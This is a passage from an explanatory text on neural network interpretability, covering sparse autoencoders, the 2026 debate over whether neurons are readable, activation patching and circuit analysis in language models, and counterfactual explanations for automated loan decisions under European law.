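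Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether this would work in a large commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, by training dictionaries of up to 34 million items on its activations. The activations came from the middle of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its results. Many items had clear meanings, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to photographs of the bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. On average, fewer than 300 items were active at a time.

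The dictionaries were also incomplete. They left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and about 65% of the items in the largest dictionary never became active. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found items for only about 60% of them.

The part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct affects the model's predictions. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that when researchers replaced a language model's activations at one layer with the best reconstructions then available, its predictions usually became as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. OpenAI reported a similar loss, equivalent to a roughly tenfold reduction in computing power, for a dictionary of 16 million items trained on GPT-4. Tracing a calculation through many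 layers requires a dictionary at each, and the errors may add up.

The sparsity penalty can also distort the features a dictionary finds. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" by two perpendicular directions, $a$ and $g$, each of length one, and that a text about dogs activates both with strength 1. A dictionary with an item for each direction describes the text exactly, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the dog item is instead the merged direction $(a+g)/\sqrt2$, it describes the text exactly on its own with strength $\sqrt2$, at a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Training favours the merged item. The "animal" item then activates for cats and horses but not for dogs, and a reader might conclude that the network does not treat dogs as animals. In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in items for the first letter of a word, which failed to activate for particular words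 that had their own items.

Different training runs also produce different dictionaries. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained dictionaries of about 131,000 items on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, an open model, and changed only the random numbers from which training started. The runs shared only about 30% of their items. An explanation is identifiable when the evidence allows only one answer of the kind sought, so these dictionaries are not identifiable. Breiman had the same problem with his small neural networks. On a more charitable reading, each dictionary is a partial sample from a much longer list of real features. This would explain why the runs differ, but a researcher who found no item for, say, deception still could not rule out that the network represents it.

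The features a dictionary finds also depend on the text it was trained on. Connor Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that a dictionary trained on general web text could not describe a small chat model's refusals with a few clear items, while one trained on chat conversations could. Researchers therefore have to guess where a feature will show up before choosing the text, which weakens the claim that the method finds things nobody thought to look for.

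Sparse autoencoders can also find apparently meaningful features in networks with random weights. This may be because any passage of text mentions only a few of the many things it could, which is the kind of structure the method looks for, and a random network largely preserves that structure. Some features found in trained networks clearly reflect learned computation, but the usual average interpretability scores do not distinguish them from the rest.

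### The dispute over neurons in 2026

All this work was based on the assumption that the neurons themselves were unreadable. Arora, Wu and colleagues questioned that assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026). They found that explaining a language model's behaviour took no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control how a model handled subject-verb agreement.

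The argument became widely known in October. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce that evidence through work on *Zoom In*. The main example was a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata also now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have.

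Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. They did not combine unrelated things, although superposition predicts that they would.

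The evidence for language models is more preliminary. In Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one side of a neuron, its positive or its negative activations, so a neuron with a different job on each side counts as two poles with one job each. An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but the two figures come from different models, tools and definitions of "interpretable", so the difference does not measure progress.

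The definition matters most when a neuron responds to things that seem unrelated. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and counts the uses as related. But an imaginative person can find a link between almost any two things, much as Bolukbasi's team could find a theme in each collection of sentences. Watching the neuron change during training gives better evidence that its uses are related than a link someone thinks of afterwards, and a description that predicts cases its author has not seen is better still.

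*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, tested descriptions in this way. AI agents experimented on neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and described each in words. A separate model, given only the description, could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This test was fairly easy, because the alternatives were random passages, most of them unrelated to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word parts. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic. Their descriptions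 also work best for strong activations, which they found account for most of the effect on the model's predictions. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of the model they studied increased its prediction loss by only 2.9%.

Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar view by looking at a neuron's effects. Each neuron in a language model adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in an open Llama model that responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist, though it looks polysemantic when judged by those inputs. An automatic description based on what activates the neuron does not mention John.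 In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

They also found that making a model recall a fact incorrectly usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of these neurons represent something related to the fact. Probes still work better for some tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons chosen by their meanings usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

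Neurons have a clear advantage over dictionary items because nobody has to train a second network to find them. They do not change with a dictionary's random seed or training text, and using them leaves no part of the activations unexplained. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises a further claim in Cammarata's essay, that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons. If that holds up, much of the work on dictionaries went into finding units that researchers already had. But a description of a neuron can still be wrong or depend on the text used to produce it, so Bolukbasi's warning still applies.

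Sceptics mostly question how much follows from the work. *Media Monitor* reports three reactions from MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier, although he wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) that the field's success stories were multiplying fast. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. The criticism that the work is a hunch applies more to the essay's language-model estimates than to the tests that Goodfire and Anthropic published in November, after these reactions.

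Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because knowing what each part does is not enough to explain how the parts work together. Knowing that a neuron adds "John" does not explain how the model determined that the question was about the fourth Gospel. Explaining how the parts work together also becomes a larger task as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed for each word or word part to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, explaining a single prediction of the larger model requires putting together about twenty times as many of them.

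## What a network uses: intervening on its inner states

In the invented two-unit network, a probe could read the input equally well from either unit. Only changing the units showed that the output depended on just one of them. Researchers can test a real network the same way by overwriting some of its activations, letting the rest of the computation run as usual and seeing what happens to the output. These experiments give good evidence of causes inside the network, but it is much harder to say what those causes explain.

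Most of the experiments below are on language models, whose layers have two main kinds of component. An attention head copies information to each word from earlier words, mostly from those it gives the highest weights. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of neurons that processes the information at each word separately. Both add their results to the residual stream.

### Activation patching

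The basic experiment compares two prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model should complete with "Paris". It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", for which the right answer is "Rome".
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the value saved from the first run.

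If the output of the third run moves towards "Paris", the copied activation carried information that the model uses to choose a city. Researchers repeat the third run for every component they want to test.

To measure the change, they usually use logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words before it converts them into probabilities. Let $LD$ be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The normalised effect is

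$$\text{effect}=\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{Colosseum}}}{LD_{\text{Eiffel}}-LD_{\text{Colosseum}}}$$

Suppose the difference is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, −4 on the Colosseum prompt and 2 after patching. The effect is then $(2+4)/(4+4)=0.75$. An effect of 0 means patching did not change the difference, and 1 means it fully restored the difference to its value on the Eiffel Tower prompt.

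The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Zhang and Nanda found that measuring probability can miss components that push against the right answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) adds that a modest change in the logit difference can look like a sudden jump in probability. Accuracy is worse for exploring, because it doesn't show a component's effect until the answer flips, but it can be a good final check.

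The results also depend on the second prompt. Instead of naming another building, some researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda suspect that this puts the network in states it never normally enters, much as some attributions run a model on impossible inputs. In GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, one attention head normally helps by signalling that a name has occurred before, but with noise it seemed to make the answers worse.

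### Direct and indirect effects

The reasoning behind patching comes from causal mediation analysis, which medical researchers use to separate the routes by which a treatment works. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches, and the aspirin patients take for them may affect the disease too. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated a network's components as intermediate steps, like the aspirin, through which the input affects the output.

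They studied gender stereotypes in versions of GPT-2. Given "The nurse said that", the model in their example continues with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.14. If "man" replaces "nurse", the ratio rises to 13.1. Let $y$ be this ratio and $z$ the activation of one component. Then

$$\text{indirect effect}=\frac{y(\text{nurse},\,z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse},\,z_{\text{nurse}})}-1\qquad \text{direct effect}=\frac{y(\text{man},\,z_{\text{nurse}})}{y(\text{nurse},\,z_{\text{nurse}})}-1$$

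To measure the indirect effect, researchers leave "nurse" in the sentence but give the component the activation it would have had for "man", which is the same as activation patching. To measure the direct effect, they change the word to "man" but keep the component's activation from "nurse", so the result shows how much the change affects the output without going through that component.

With a related set of sentences, Vig and colleagues found that patching 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had as much effect as patching all of them. Many heads reduced the effect, which lowered the total that the ten matched, so the result doesn't show that the other 134 do nothing. They also ran an untrained copy of the model. On the sentences about professions, changing the word had an average total effect of 112 in the trained model and 0.12 in the untrained one, so the stereotype came from training.

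### Testing a stated algorithm

A large indirect effect shows that a component matters but not what it computes. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) therefore begin with an algorithm the network might be following and test the algorithm's predictions.

Their example is a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two, holds their sum at some location $L$ inside the network, and then adds the third. If researchers run this algorithm on (1, 2, 3) but replace the intermediate sum with the one from (4, 5, 6), it gives $4+5+3=12$. They then copy the network's activations at $L$ from its run on (4, 5, 6) into its run on (1, 2, 3). An answer of 12 supports the hypothesis. If $L$ held only the second number, the answer would be $1+5+3=9$, and if $L$ held the full total, it would be 15.

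An experiment of this kind is an interchange intervention. If the network and the algorithm agree for every pair of inputs and every intermediate step, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network: a simpler description in which interventions have the same results. Real networks rarely agree perfectly, so researchers report the share of interventions on which the two agree, which *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses as its measure of faithfulness:

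$$\text{interchange intervention accuracy}=\frac{\text{interventions with the same output}}{\text{all interventions tested}}$$

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a difficult test of logic, in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. A version of BERT got 88% of the cases right, while an older kind of network got 46%. For each step of a logical algorithm, the researchers took 1,000 examples and looked for the largest group in which every swap had the predicted result. They found sizeable groups for almost every step in BERT and much smaller ones in the weaker network. BERT thus followed the algorithm on part of the data, and the researchers could identify which part.

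In the same study, probes could read the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location the researchers tried, but swapping activations had the predicted effect at only a few. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extends the tests to variables spread over many neurons, for which researchers must search for directions as well as locations.

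### A circuit for choosing a name

Researchers can also start without a proposed algorithm and trace a behaviour back through the network to find a circuit, a set of connected parts that carries out one task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model assigned a higher logit to the right name, here "Mary", than to the other name in 99.3% of their test sentences. The average difference across all the sentences was 3.56.

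They worked backwards from the output with path patching, which changes what one head sends to particular later components without changing its other effects. The main heads they found carry out three steps. At the second "John", some heads signal that the name has occurred before. Others pass this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers a third group, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. The complete circuit has 26 heads, including some that make the right answer less likely.

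To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of it. This figure measures only how strongly the model prefers one name to another in sentences from 15 templates. The averages also preserved information about grammar. The researchers left all the MLPs in place, and the model cannot do the task if every MLP after the first is removed.

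Better evidence came from using the circuit to predict mistakes. If the model relies on spotting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" too should cause errors. When the researchers added a sentence about Mary having a good day, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an added sentence about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, but the circuit did predict which repeated name would cause more errors.

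The researchers also removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model to test whether the two still behaved alike. The two did when the researchers removed heads at random or one type at a time. But when they searched for the worst combinations, they found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the full model up to 3.09 apart, almost as much as the original difference between the names. The circuit evidently left out some of the mechanisms the full model used to predict the name.

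### Attribution graphs

Attention heads are large components that may do different jobs in different sentences. In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a way to trace smaller parts. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder, except that its dictionary learns to imitate the outputs of a model's MLPs. Each item in the dictionary reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

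The researchers then replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a transcoder that had 10 million features. This changed the most likely next word or word part for half of the test prompts. The prompts were harder than average, because the researchers chose ones that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

To explain a single prompt, they use a more exact copy. They fix the attention weights at the values from the original run and add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, as unexplained error terms. The copy's output then matches the original exactly, but only because the researchers built it to. In this copy, an active item $s$ affects a later item $t$ in proportion to its activation:

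$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. An attribution graph has an arrow for each such effect. It runs from the words of the prompt, through the dictionary items, to the predicted word.

One graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, adds 36 and 59. Some paths estimate the sum, while another uses the 6 and the 9 to find the last digit, 5. Together they give 95. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of the items for a number ending in 6. The model answered 98, as if it had kept the estimate but taken the last digit from 9 + 9. But reversing the items for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning would predict, so the graph captured the two paths better than their exact arithmetic.

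The graphs are incomplete. For one representative prompt, about 80% of the input to the important parts of the graph came from known items or words, and the rest came from error terms. Only about 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error term. Researchers then prune the graphs to make them readable, which typically removes nine-tenths of the parts and a fifth of the behaviour explained.

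The graphs also describe the copy, so the researchers had to check them against the original model. They switched off items in the original and measured the effect on later items. The graphs' ranking of these effects agreed fairly well with the measured ranking (a correlation of 0.72). But when the researchers made the same change in the copy and the original and compared the full results, the differences grew from layer to layer.

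Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also cannot show why the model attends to one word rather than another. When a model has read "Aunt Sally" and completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph correctly traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain how the model found it. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless in many cases of this kind. The circuit for choosing between Mary and John also depends on where the model attends, since its signal about the repeated name works by changing which words the name movers attend to.

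### Redundancy and self-repair

Even a perfectly executed intervention can give the wrong impression of what a network uses. Suppose that a network's output is the larger of two activations:

$$y=\max(a,b),\qquad a=b=1$$

| Activations removed (set to 0) | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| $a$ | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 |
| Both | 0 |

A researcher who removes one activation at a time will conclude that neither matters. If they instead start with both at 0 and restore one at a time, each restores the whole output, so the measured effects are 1 each and add up to 2. Both experiments are correct, since the first shows that neither activation is necessary and the second shows that each is sufficient.

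Averaging over the two orders, as Shapley values do, gives each activation a score of 0.5. The scores are also 0.5 each in a network that computes $(a+b)/2$, where removing either activation halves the output. A single score for each part therefore can't distinguish two parts that can each produce the full output alone from two that each contribute half of it.

Something similar happens in language models. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, although they had expected the circuit to fail. Other heads had taken over. They identified eight of these backup heads, only four of which had closely resembled name movers before the removal. Unlike $b$ in the $\max$ example, which is already at 1 when someone removes $a$, the backup heads changed what they did in response to the removal, so a description of the undamaged network might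 leave them out.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one part. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in language models trained without dropout. They named it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones.

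### Finding a fact and changing it

If interventions can locate where a network stores a fact, engineers might be able to correct the fact by editing that part. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues seemed to show that this was possible in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. In a procedure they called causal tracing, they gave the model about a thousand factual prompts, added noise to the subject of each (such as "Eiffel Tower") and restored activations from a run without noise. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. At the last word part of the subject, restoring the outputs of several neighbouring MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. The team concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts. By altering the weights of one such MLP, they then made the model treat the Eiffel Tower as being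 in Rome.

The tracing result depends partly on the noise. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with 145 pairs of prompts, swapping one subject for another instead of adding noise, the clear peak near layer 16 largely disappeared. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps. They do not conclude that the noise results are illusory. For some arithmetic tasks in another model, swaps gave the sharper peak.

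Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that knowing where tracing located a fact was almost no help in deciding where to edit it. They edited facts at different layers, mainly in a model called GPT-J, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that fact and layer. In the standard kind of edit, which replaces a true answer with a false one, the choice of layer alone accounted for about 95% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing results raised that figure by about a tenth of a percentage point. Even in the variant of editing most closely related to tracing, they added only about three points.

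The $\max$ network shows how this can happen. If $a=0$ and $b=1$, the output comes entirely from $b$, but an engineer can still change it to 5 by setting $a$ to 5. A successful edit therefore shows that a part can control the output, but not that it produced the original answer. In a language model, every layer adds to the same residual stream, so new weights in many places may be able to override an old answer.

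### Directions that mislead

The problem gets worse when researchers search for a direction to patch, because the search can find one that works for the wrong reason. Add a third unit to the network from the discussion of probes and change its outgoing weights:

$$h_1=x,\qquad h_2=x,\qquad h_3=0,\qquad y=h_1+0\cdot h_2+2h_3$$

The second unit, $h_2$, follows the input but does not affect the output, and the third, $h_3$, could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose we patch the direction that combines the two equally, $(0,1,1)/\sqrt2$, from a run with $x=1$ into a run with $x=0$. The units change from $(0,0,0)$ to $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and the output changes from 0 to 1, just as if the input had changed. The patch appears to succeed completely, even though it leaves $h_1$ unchanged and $h_1$ alone determines the output in normal use. Patching all of $h_2$ and $h_3$ would have revealed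 the mistake, since $h_3$ is 0 in both runs and the output would have stayed at 0.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, reported the same pattern in the task with Mary and John. They found a single direction in one MLP layer of GPT-2 small. Patching that direction cut the logit difference by nearly half, but patching the entire layer did not reduce it. They called such results interpretability illusions.

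Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, who had helped develop the criticized search method, published a reply in 2024. They argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covered explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves would accept, and that the illusions seen in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions. The two sides also preferred different measures. Makelov and colleagues judged a patch by the change in logit difference rather than by how often it flipped the model's answer, and the flip rate is closer to the measure used for causal abstraction.

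The reply makes a fair point about the definition, since a direction can include an unused component and still be a reasonable description of how the network represents something. But a successful patch still doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. In the three-unit network the patch succeeds and the explanation is wrong, whatever that failure is called.

### Several explanations for one network

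Méloux and colleagues describe another problem with the $\max$ network in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Suppose $a$ and $b$ both copy an input $x$ that is either 0 or 1, and we test possible circuits in the usual way, by setting everything outside the circuit to 0. The circuit containing only $a$, the circuit containing only $b$, and the circuit containing both all give the right output every time. The evidence fits all three explanations, so the explanation is not identifiable.

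Preferring small circuits rules out the circuit with both $a$ and $b$, which is the complete description. It gives no reason to choose between the other two, because $a$ and $b$ play identical roles. If a further intervention sets $a$ to 1 while $x$ is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only $b$ wrongly predicts 0. Setting $b$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $a$ in the same way, leaving the circuit with both. Interchange interventions perform this test automatically, since they give $a$ the value it would have had for the other input. This is easy with two known paths, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

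Maxime Méloux and another group of colleagues had measured the problem earlier in 2025 in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and on average more than 500 ways to read each circuit as a set of logical operations. When they instead started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network, several algorithms passed the tests of causal abstraction, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the network. Many incompatible circuits remained even when the team kept only the smallest faithful ones.

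Denis Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that causal abstraction can become uninformative if researchers may use any mapping between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some mapping makes the two match. A sufficiently complicated mapping can do the computation itself, just as a powerful probe can work out an answer that the network never computed. In one experiment, flexible mappings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, even though those models cannot do the task with Mary and John.

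Researchers can avoid this by allowing only simple mappings, such as linear ones. This restriction is reasonable if networks represent features as directions, but the conclusion then depends on that assumption. Readers can learn little from a perfect score unless they know which mappings the researchers allowed.

### Untrained networks and a proposed remedy

The untrained-network control for probes works for other methods too, and it becomes a formal test when researchers use many untrained copies. If $B$ is the number of copies, Méloux and colleagues estimate the probability of doing so well by chance as

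$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of untrained copies that score at least as well}}{B+1}$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.048, just under the conventional limit of 0.05.

In each test, they compared probes on a trained network with probes on 100 untrained copies. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the untrained copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. In a third test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small language model. A probe on the model's word representations, before any later layer had processed them, explained about 45% of the variation. After random layers had processed them, a probe still explained about 38%, though probes did clearly better by the end of the trained layers.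 These results do not show that the trained networks lack the information, since random layers can pass on much of what is already in the words.

Untrained copies can expose a method that succeeds too easily, but they can't choose between the 85 circuits for XOR. Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and state what it is an estimate of. Let $q$ be a question about the network, such as what it would output if someone changed a particular activation, and let $D$ measure the distance between two answers. The error of an explanation $e$ is its average distance from the truth:

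$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{the network's answer to } q,\ \text{the answer that } e \text{ gives to } q)\big]$$

An explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the smallest error. Researchers should therefore report which behaviour and which inputs they are explaining, what questions the explanation must answer, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how much error remains. If several candidates share the smallest error, researchers should report all of them.

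For the Mary and John circuit, the behaviour is the model's preference for one name over the other in sentences from 15 templates. The candidates are sets of attention heads, with all other heads held at their averages. The remaining error is 13% of the logit difference. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer, and its output was about as close to the full model's as the larger circuit's was. It is therefore fair to say that they found a circuit that performs this task, but not that they found the only one.

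Under the proposal, researchers can still choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer, but readers can at least see the choice. Researchers also cannot make an explanation identifiable by asking less of it, because when some candidate answers every question correctly, dropping questions can add ties but never break them. Someone who believes that a network follows one true algorithm still needs evidence that rules out the others. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses.

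How much a tie matters depends on how people plan to use the explanation. In the $\max$ network, the circuit with only $a$ predicts the output for every input as well as the complete circuit. But an engineer who relies on it to remove the behaviour will delete $a$ and see no change.

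## The aim of giving people reasons they can contest

An engineer who deletes the wrong part of a network can see that the behaviour is still there and try again, but someone refused a loan usually gets one explanation and no chance to run the model. The same is true of a rejected job applicant, or a defendant whom a judge keeps in jail partly because of a risk score. These people need reasons that are true of the decision, that they can understand, and that they can use to challenge the decision or to change something and apply again. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who get no insight into a decision cannot challenge it even when it is discriminatory or mistaken.

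These needs can conflict. An exact account of the calculation would be faithful to the decision, but hardly anyone could understand it, while a short list of factors is readable because it omits most of the calculation. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, also distinguishes contesting a decision from getting a better one later. Suppose a lender turns down an applicant of 55, and age accounts for 40% of the rejection. An applicant who knows this can complain of age discrimination but cannot change their age. Advice to cancel some credit cards may be just as accurate, and may help them get the loan next year. But if the lender mentions only the cards, the applicant won't learn that they have grounds for a complaint.

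### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining a decision by describing a change to the person's data that would have altered it, without describing how the model works. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan but would have got it with £45,000.

To find such a change, a program keeps the trained model $f$ fixed and searches for altered data $x'$ that reach the required score $y'$ while staying close to the applicant's real data $x$:

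$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term penalises altered data that miss the required score, and the program raises $\lambda$ step by step until the miss is small enough. The second term is the distance between the real and altered data:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how far people typically are from the median on input $k$. Dividing a change by it makes the change count as small if people commonly differ by that much. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones favours solutions that change only one or two inputs, which are easier to explain.

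Take an invented lender that measures everything in thousands of pounds and approves loans at a score of 40:

$$\text{score}=\text{income}-3\times\text{card debt}+2\times\text{savings}$$

An applicant with an income of £30,000, card debt of £5,000 and savings of £5,000 scores $30-15+10=25$. Each of these changes would be enough for approval:

| Change | Amount | MAD | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
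| Income rises to £45,000 | £15,000 | £10,000 | 1.5 |
| Card debt falls to zero | £5,000 | £2,500 | 2.0 |
| Savings rise to £12,500 | £7,500 | £3,000 | 2.5 |

The nearest change is the one to income if distance is weighted, but the one to the debt if distance is simply the amount in pounds. Both explanations are true of the model, so whoever chooses the distance measure also chooses which reason the applicant hears. Wachter and colleagues point out that several varied counterfactuals are often more informative than the nearest one alone.

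They ran into the problem themselves with a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. When they measured distance by plain squared differences, the search tended to change earlier grades, which vary over a narrow range, and sometimes produced impossible ones, such as an average of 8.4. With the weighted distance, it changed the exam score instead and kept earlier grades the same.

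In the examples from Wachter and colleagues, the search for counterfactuals also changed the race of the Black students. One of them would have had an average prediction if they had been white and had an exam score of 33.5. This is direct evidence that the prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, although they came from the same network. A counterfactual can therefore reveal that a model uses a forbidden factor, but the absence of that factor from someone's explanation doesn't show that the model ignores it. Wachter and colleagues think that large statistical comparisons are generally a better way to find bias than explanations of single decisions.

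Unlike most attributions, a counterfactual shows exactly what would change the decision, and a lender can check it by running the model once. Counterfactuals also help people catch wrong data. If the refusal letter gives the applicant's income as £30,000 and they earn £45,000, they have found the mistake and know that it is why they were refused the loan.

### Moving the score or lowering the risk

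Using a counterfactual as advice is riskier, because the calculation holds every other input constant and people often can't do that. In the invented example, clearing the card debt leads to approval only if the savings stay at £5,000. An applicant who pays off the debt from those savings scores $30-0+0=30$, ten points short of approval.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models. They argued that accurate ones are hard to build and harder to explain to the public, and that someone checking a file for errors doesn't need one. This is a good defence of using counterfactuals to check files. But they also recommend counterfactuals as guidance on how to get a better result, and an applicant using them that way has to know what else will change.

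An applicant can also raise their score without changing the real risk, as when Lipton's borrower asks for a higher credit limit. Paying off a debt out of higher earnings probably improves both the score and the chance of repayment. A refused applicant may not care about the difference at first, since they get the loan either way, but a loan they cannot repay will leave them worse off than the refusal did. Later applicants are affected too, because if enough borrowers learn to raise their limits, debt ratios will stop predicting repayment, and the advice will no longer work once the lender retrains the model.

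In 2023 Gunnar König and colleagues argued that advice should aim to improve the real outcome, not just reverse the model's decision. This requires causal knowledge, which is scarce in lending because lenders observe repayment only from the people they lent to. Without it, a lender can truthfully tell an applicant what would have changed the decision, but should not present that change as a way to become a safer borrower.

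### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. When such a decision is allowed, the person may ask for human intervention and contest the result. People also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". But the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage, and Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in 2017 that this was the wrong question, because the various rights together required explanation in practice. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) likewise treats the right to challenge a decision as a sign of an implicit right to explanation.

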